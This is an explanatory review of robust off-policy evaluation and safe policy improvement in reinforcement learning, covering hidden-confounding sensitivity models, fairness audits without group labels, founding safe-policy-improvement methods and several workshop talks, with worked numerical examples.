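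Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, measuring the improvement over choosing treatments at random. With a true $\Gamma$ of 2, standard methods that ignore confounding did best, with an improvement of 1.31, against 1.21 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 1.12 for Hess and colleagues' new method. The new method led Kallus and Zhou's by 1.00 to 0.70 when $\Gamma$ was 4, and by 0.66 to 0.22 when it was 8. Kallus and Zhou's method fell behind largely because it returns to its baseline as $\Gamma$ grows. This lowers its average performance, but a method meant to avoid harm should return to its baseline when the evidence is weak.

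The comparison also mixes two goals. Hess and colleagues mainly choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and treat this as equivalent to choosing the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. Jin and colleagues point out that the two goals can lead to different policies. In the hospital at $\Gamma=3$, up to 67% of patients could have bad outcomes if everyone is treated, and up to 87% if no one is, so an analyst who compares only these worst cases would treat everyone. But the rate without treatment could be as low as 60%, in which case treating everyone would make things worse by nearly 7 points. An analyst who must not do worse than the baseline of no treatment would therefore treat no one.

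Guarding against hidden confounders does not necessarily mean intervening less, unless the analyst explicitly protects the baseline. In a study of Head Start, a US preschool programme for low-income families, Jin and colleagues maximized the worst-case outcome, and the share of children they would enroll rose from 5.1% to 7.6% as they allowed for more confounding.

Jin and colleagues also found outside evidence for choosing $\Gamma$ in one case, from a kind of experiment most hospitals don't have. A US job-training study had randomized who was eligible for training, though not who took part. The randomized eligibility gave separate limits on the effect of training, and they picked the smallest $\Gamma$ whose lower bound did not exceed the lower of those limits. This value was 4.5, far above the values in the hormone study.

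### Hidden confounding over long horizons

All of this concerns a single decision. Over a sequence of decisions, the uncertainty about each weight multiplies. At $\Gamma=2$ and a 50% chance of treatment, the largest permitted weight for each decision is twice the smallest, so over 20 decisions the weight on a course of treatment could vary by a factor of about a million.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by combining the sensitivity model with the stationary density ratios from the talk's setting. They split the state into a recorded part $s$ and an unrecorded part $u$. The behavior policy may depend on both, while the target policy uses only $s$. The density ratio $w$ must still satisfy a balance condition, now in the form

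$$E\!\left[\frac{\pi^e(a\mid s)}{\pi^b(a\mid s,u)}\,w(s)\;\Big|\;s'=k\right]=w(k)\quad\text{for every state } k,$$

together with an average of 1. If the analyst knew $\pi^b(a\mid s,u)$, the condition would determine $w$ and hence the value of the target policy. Since the sensitivity model only limits that probability, many density ratios are possible, and each implies a different value. Kallus and Zhou report the smallest and largest of these values.

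The method requires "memoryless" confounding, meaning that the density ratio does not depend on the hidden factor $u$. Their examples are a factor that stays fixed for each patient, such as socioeconomic status, and one that is redrawn at random at every step. Frailty that worsens because of earlier treatment would not qualify. They argue that some such restriction is unavoidable, because if past actions could influence the hidden factor in arbitrary ways, an analyst might have to be "infinitely conservative" over an infinite horizon.

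The bounds are also hard to compute. Checking whether one density ratio is possible is easy, but finding the extreme values requires solving an optimization problem whose exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Kallus and Zhou propose an approximate search and demonstrate it on small simulated problems. If such a search stops before it reaches the true extremes, the range it returns is too narrow, and anyone relying on it will underestimate the uncertainty. Kallus and Zhou present the bounds as a way to "ensure safety" when someone later uses them to choose a policy, a step the paper leaves to others. Hess and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Andrew Bennett, Kallus and others with an efficient estimator for sequential problems of this kind.

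### Auditing fairness without group labels

Records can also omit who belongs to which group. US law bars lenders from collecting race or ethnicity for most loans other than mortgages, so regulators who suspect discrimination have to infer applicants' race or ethnicity. A common method estimates each applicant's race from surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used this method in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

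In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) show that such data generally cannot determine the disparity between groups. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and addresses and another, such as the census, with groups and addresses, but nothing that links a person's group to that person's decision. Suppose a neighborhood has 100 residents, 50 of them in group A, and the lender approves 60 of the 100. If it approved all 50 residents outside group A, it approved only 10 of the 50 in A. It could also have approved all 50 in A, or any number in between, so the approval rate for A could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

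In general, if a share $p$ of residents belongs to the group and the lender approves a share $q$, the share who are both in the group and approved lies between $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$. The range narrows when the address predicts group membership more accurately. In a neighborhood where 95% of residents belong to A, the same overall approval rate means that A's approval rate must be between 58% and 63%. Kallus and colleagues combine these limits across all neighborhoods and prove that, for two groups, the resulting range of disparities is the tightest possible.

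An auditor can get a single number by assuming that group and decision are unrelated among people with the same address. In the mixed neighborhood, this would set both groups' approval rates at 60%, which assumes there is no discrimination within it. Like sequential ignorability, the assumption replaces a range with a single value, and the auditor cannot confirm it from the two datasets.

To test the method, Kallus and colleagues used public mortgage data in which applicants had reported their own race. They took a random sample of 14,903 applications from 2011 and 2012, from White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants earning up to $100,000 a year, and hid the race labels. They computed the range of possible gaps in approval rates using county, income, or both as stand-ins for race. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and none excluded zero, so an auditor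 with only these data could not have said which group the lenders favored. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the ranges, so more applications would hardly have narrowed them.

Kallus and colleagues call their assessments "reliable and robust", whereas the work on confounding refers to safety. The difference makes sense because an audit measures decisions someone else has made and does not recommend a new policy. An audit's usefulness depends mostly on the stand-in variables. County narrowed the ranges more than income did, and adding income to county narrowed them very little further. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges became small.

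## How the talk fits with the other speakers and with safe policy improvement

Kallus and Zhou say that an older line of research, safe policy improvement, inspired the name of their confounding method. The goal of that research is to choose a new policy that is guaranteed to do no worse than a given baseline policy. This requires an estimate of how the new policy would perform, which was the subject of Kallus's talk. It also requires a rule for when the estimate is good enough to act on, and the talk's abstract does not give one.

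### What the guarantee promises

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give the current definition. A method takes a dataset and a baseline policy $\pi_b$ and returns a new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$. In essence, the new policy must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $\rho$ is a policy's value, $\zeta$ is the loss the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure.

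The probability comes from randomness in the data. Whether a particular policy beats the baseline is fixed, but a hospital's records might by chance make a bad policy look good. If 1,000 hospitals with independent records used such a method with $\zeta=0$ and $\delta=0.05$, on average at most 50 would adopt a rule worse than their doctors' own. A method that always returned the baseline would also meet the definition, so researchers measure how often a method finds an improvement as well as how often it errs.

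### Two founding methods

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) treats the choice of whether to accept a new policy as a statistical test. The user sets a minimum performance, typically an estimate of what the current policy achieves. The algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories to select one promising candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its value. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

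The split matters because every test has its own chance of passing a bad policy. With two bad policies and one dataset, the chance of passing at least one can be as high as $2\delta$. Repeating the procedure as new data arrive also raises the chance of accepting a bad policy. The original paper put the chance of ever doing so over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to $k\delta$. For ten rounds at $\delta=0.05$, the correction raises the bound from 10% to 50%.

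Thomas and colleagues offer three lower bounds. The strictest holds for any number of trajectories and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data to gauge their variability), are approximations. In simulations with 100,000 trials at each sample size, the strict 95% bound was never wrong, so it was far lower than necessary. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, the strict bound led to improvements with 900 trajectories, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. The bootstrap did so with as few as 50. Every version wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time.

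Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a model of the environment instead. All three later helped organize the 2019 workshop, and Ghavamzadeh had also worked on the 2015 paper. From the data, they estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and they bound the error of each estimate. The set $\Xi$ contains every model $\xi$ within those bounds. They then look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

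$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big).$$

This formula evaluates both policies in the same possible world. Suppose the new policy gains 1 more than the baseline in a state with plenty of data, and both policies then take the same action in a poorly understood state, where the result is either 10 or −10. The new policy's total is 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. A standard test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, so it rejects the new policy even though that policy is certain to be better. The baseline would also fail this test against itself. Petrik and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 1 in both worlds.

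It also allows a policy to depart from the baseline only in the states where the data support a change, whereas Thomas and colleagues' test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. The exact problem is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's actions as known. This is reasonable when the baseline produced plenty of data, but it weakens the strict guarantee. In their tests on a simulated website and on trading energy with a battery, the approximation usually did best. On the website, treating the estimated model as correct could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

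Kallus and Zhou's worst-case regret has the same structure, with possible hidden confounders in place of possible transition models. (Kallus and Zhou appear to have swapped their one-line descriptions of the two founding papers.) More data narrows Petrik and colleagues' error bound but not the range that Kallus and Zhou allow for confounding, which the analyst sets. For ten states and two actions at $\delta=0.05$, the error bound falls from about 0.51 with 100 observations of each action in each state to about 0.05 with 10,000, on a scale where 2 is complete disagreement.

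### What a more accurate estimate adds

Suppose an analyst estimates that a new treatment rule would raise the average reward by 0.05. If the standard error is 0.04, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about −0.016, so harm remains plausible. If a more efficient estimator reduces the standard error to 0.01, the lower bound is about 0.034, which largely rules out harm if the assumptions hold. The less efficient estimator would need 16 times as much data to reach the same precision. With the efficient one, the analyst can therefore certify a real improvement that they might otherwise miss with the same data.

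The estimate alone doesn't provide the guarantee. If 20 candidate rules were all exactly as good as the baseline, and their estimation errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best-looking rule would show a gain of about 0.075 on average. There would be a 64% chance that at least one passed a 5% test. An analyst who adopts the rule with the highest estimate has no protection against these false gains, however efficient the estimator. Separate test data or a stricter threshold would provide that protection.

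Double reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate to replace the estimator in Thomas and colleagues' test, which weights whole trajectories and so suffers from the curse of horizon. The version for long horizons, however, needs a complete state and rules that do not change. Thomas and colleagues' strict bound remains valid when the recorded observations omit part of the true state, provided that the policies that produced the data used only those observations and that their action probabilities are known. In a setting like digital advertising, where a company's own software chose the past actions, the older method may be safer for short sequences. For long ones, its bound will usually be too loose to certify anything.

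Kallus later worked on safe policy improvement directly, for single decisions, as a co-author of *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies policies that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Cho and colleagues note that Thomas and colleagues' method compares a candidate policy with a fixed number and ignores the uncertainty in that number. Their test instead estimates the difference between the candidate and the baseline policy, using an efficient estimator of the same family as the one in the talk. Only people whom the two policies treat differently enter the calculation. If the policies differ for one patient in ten, the standard error of 0.04 in the earlier example would fall to roughly 0.013, and the same gain of 0.05 would pass the test. The method can also test several cutoffs at once, with bounds that account for the number of tests. Cho and colleagues still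 assume no unobserved confounders, which a randomized experiment ensures but hospital records do not.

Off-policy evaluation can also act as a check while a system is still learning. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) computes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward so far plus the reward from the next policy to be tried. If the total could fall below, say, 90% of what the baseline would have earned, the system uses the baseline for that round.

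### Four other talks

There is no known record of exchanges between the workshop's speakers, so the comparisons here are inferences from their abstracts and related work. Four of the other talks deal with uncertainties similar to those in Kallus's.

Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, in *Combining Statistical methods with Human Input for Evaluation and Optimization*, addressed choices that the data cannot settle even when an estimator reaches Kallus's efficiency bounds. Doshi-Velez proposed letting human experts choose from a varied set of policies whose estimated outcomes are statistically indistinguishable, and having experts examine whatever an estimate is most sensitive to. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) develops a method of the second kind, which looks for the recorded transitions whose removal would change the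 estimate most. If an estimated gain of 0.05 becomes a loss when one patient's record is left out, a doctor can check whether that record shows a real recovery or a typing error. This check can expose a fragile estimate, but confirming that the record is correct does not make the sample any larger.

Scott Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, shared Kallus's interest in efficient off-policy evaluation. He also raised a problem that Kallus's abstract does not, which is that a robot learning by imitation does not know what reward the demonstrator was pursuing. One way to get a probabilistic guarantee is to work out which reward functions fit the demonstrations, how probable each is, and how far the robot's policy would fall short under each. If the shortfall is zero under a reward function with 60% probability, 0.1 under one with 37% and 2 under one with 3%, then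 it is at most 0.1 with 97% probability. The guarantee depends on the candidate reward functions including the right one.

Daniel Kuhn of EPFL spoke about making decisions from a limited number of independent samples. According to the abstract on NeurIPS's workshop page, the method guards against the worst distribution within a given distance of the observed one, measured by relative entropy. Suppose a treatment failed for 20 of 100 patients. With a distance of 0.03, the worst case is a failure rate of about 31%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds a worst case computed in this way is at most $e^{-100\times0.03}$, or about 5%. With 10,000 patients, a distance of 0.0003 gives the same 5% bound, and the worst case for an observed rate of 20% drops to about 21%.

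Thorsten Joachims spoke about search engines and recommender systems, where past rankings bias the data. Suppose users look at the first result 90% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, and each result would interest a fifth of the users who see it. Over 1,000 searches, the first gets 180 clicks and the tenth gets 20, so a system that learns from raw clicks will keep the first on top. The standard correction, a form of importance sampling, divides each count by the chance that a user looked, which gives 200 for both. Joachims also argued that ranking can be unfair even with unbiased data. If one item is slightly more relevant than another, a strict ranking can still give it nine times the attention. Better estimation does not solve that problem, because it comes from the goal the designers gave the system.

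The remaining speakers were Dimitar Filev of Ford, on driving policies for autonomous vehicles; Marco Pavone of Stanford, on safe interaction between robots and people; a speaker from Georgia Tech, on optimization over many stages; and one from the Technion, on robots that show a person an imagined plan before acting.

### Errors that more data would not remove

| Speaker | Main uncertainty | Would more records of the same kind help? |
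|---|---|---|
| Kallus | a new policy's average reward | yes, if the state is complete and no common cause is missing |
| Kuhn | the distribution behind a sample | yes |
| Niekum | the demonstrator's reward | only if new demonstrations distinguish between possible rewards |
| Joachims | interest in items that users rarely saw | only with a correction for position |
| Doshi-Velez | which of several similar-looking policies to choose | sometimes |

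Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to handle, and the talk's efficiency bounds measure it. A wrong model is harder to deal with. Petrik and colleagues' error bounds shrink with more data, but only for the states the analyst has defined. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that standard methods for safe policy improvement take those states as given rather than learning how to represent them. Records can still reveal some mistakes in how the states are defined. For example, if yesterday's dose helps predict tomorrow's condition even after accounting for today's chart, the chart is not a complete state.

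An unrecorded common cause leaves no such trace. If unrecorded frailty made a harmful rule look beneficial, the rule would pass Thomas and colleagues' test with greater statistical confidence as more records were added.

### Whether worst-case methods are too cautious

In NeurIPS's call for papers, the workshop's organizers complained of overly cautious methods. The 2020 paper on influential transitions makes a similar criticism, arguing that in most real applications, error bounds for off-policy evaluation are either too conservative to be useful or depend on assumptions that usually fail.

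Some of this caution is avoidable. Petrik and colleagues' example shows that comparing one policy's worst case with another's best case can lead one to reject a policy that is certain to be an improvement. Kuhn replied more generally that if one limits the probability that a decision turns out worse than predicted, the worst-case method in the talk gives the least conservative predictions that respect the limit. This is a strong answer for independent samples, but it doesn't settle how strict the limit should be, and it doesn't cover data with hidden confounders.

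*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the caution further by combining the two founding approaches. Its method finds a set of policies that all look nearly optimal and makes no recommendation for patients on whom those policies disagree. Those patients get the baseline treatment, and the combined policy must then pass a test on separate data. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method kept its error rate at or below the permitted 5%. With at least 1,000 records, it found improvements more often than Thomas and colleagues' method, but with 500 or fewer, simply testing the best-looking policy worked better. Like Cho and colleagues, Sawarni and colleagues consider only single decisions without hidden confounding.

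For sequences of decisions, the strict guarantees still require enormous amounts of data. SPIBB, a popular method, changes the baseline's behavior only for actions that appear often enough in the records. Engelen and colleagues give a formula for this threshold. With ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.9, $\delta=0.05$ and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula requires about 3.5 million observations of each action in each state. Researchers usually pick a much lower threshold and accept a weaker guarantee. Engelen and colleagues reduce the requirement by pooling observations from different situations that must share the same probabilities, such as the chance that a particular component fails. This cut the data needed by orders of magnitude in their tests, but it helps only when such structure is known to exist.

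More caution can even improve performance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also guards against unsafe states, which the baseline may not avoid. It adds a "shield", which uses the data to estimate the worst-case risk of each action and removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. The user has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. In most tests on four simulated benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. A likely reason is that with few records, some dangerous actions look good by chance, and the shield removes them before the algorithm can choose them.
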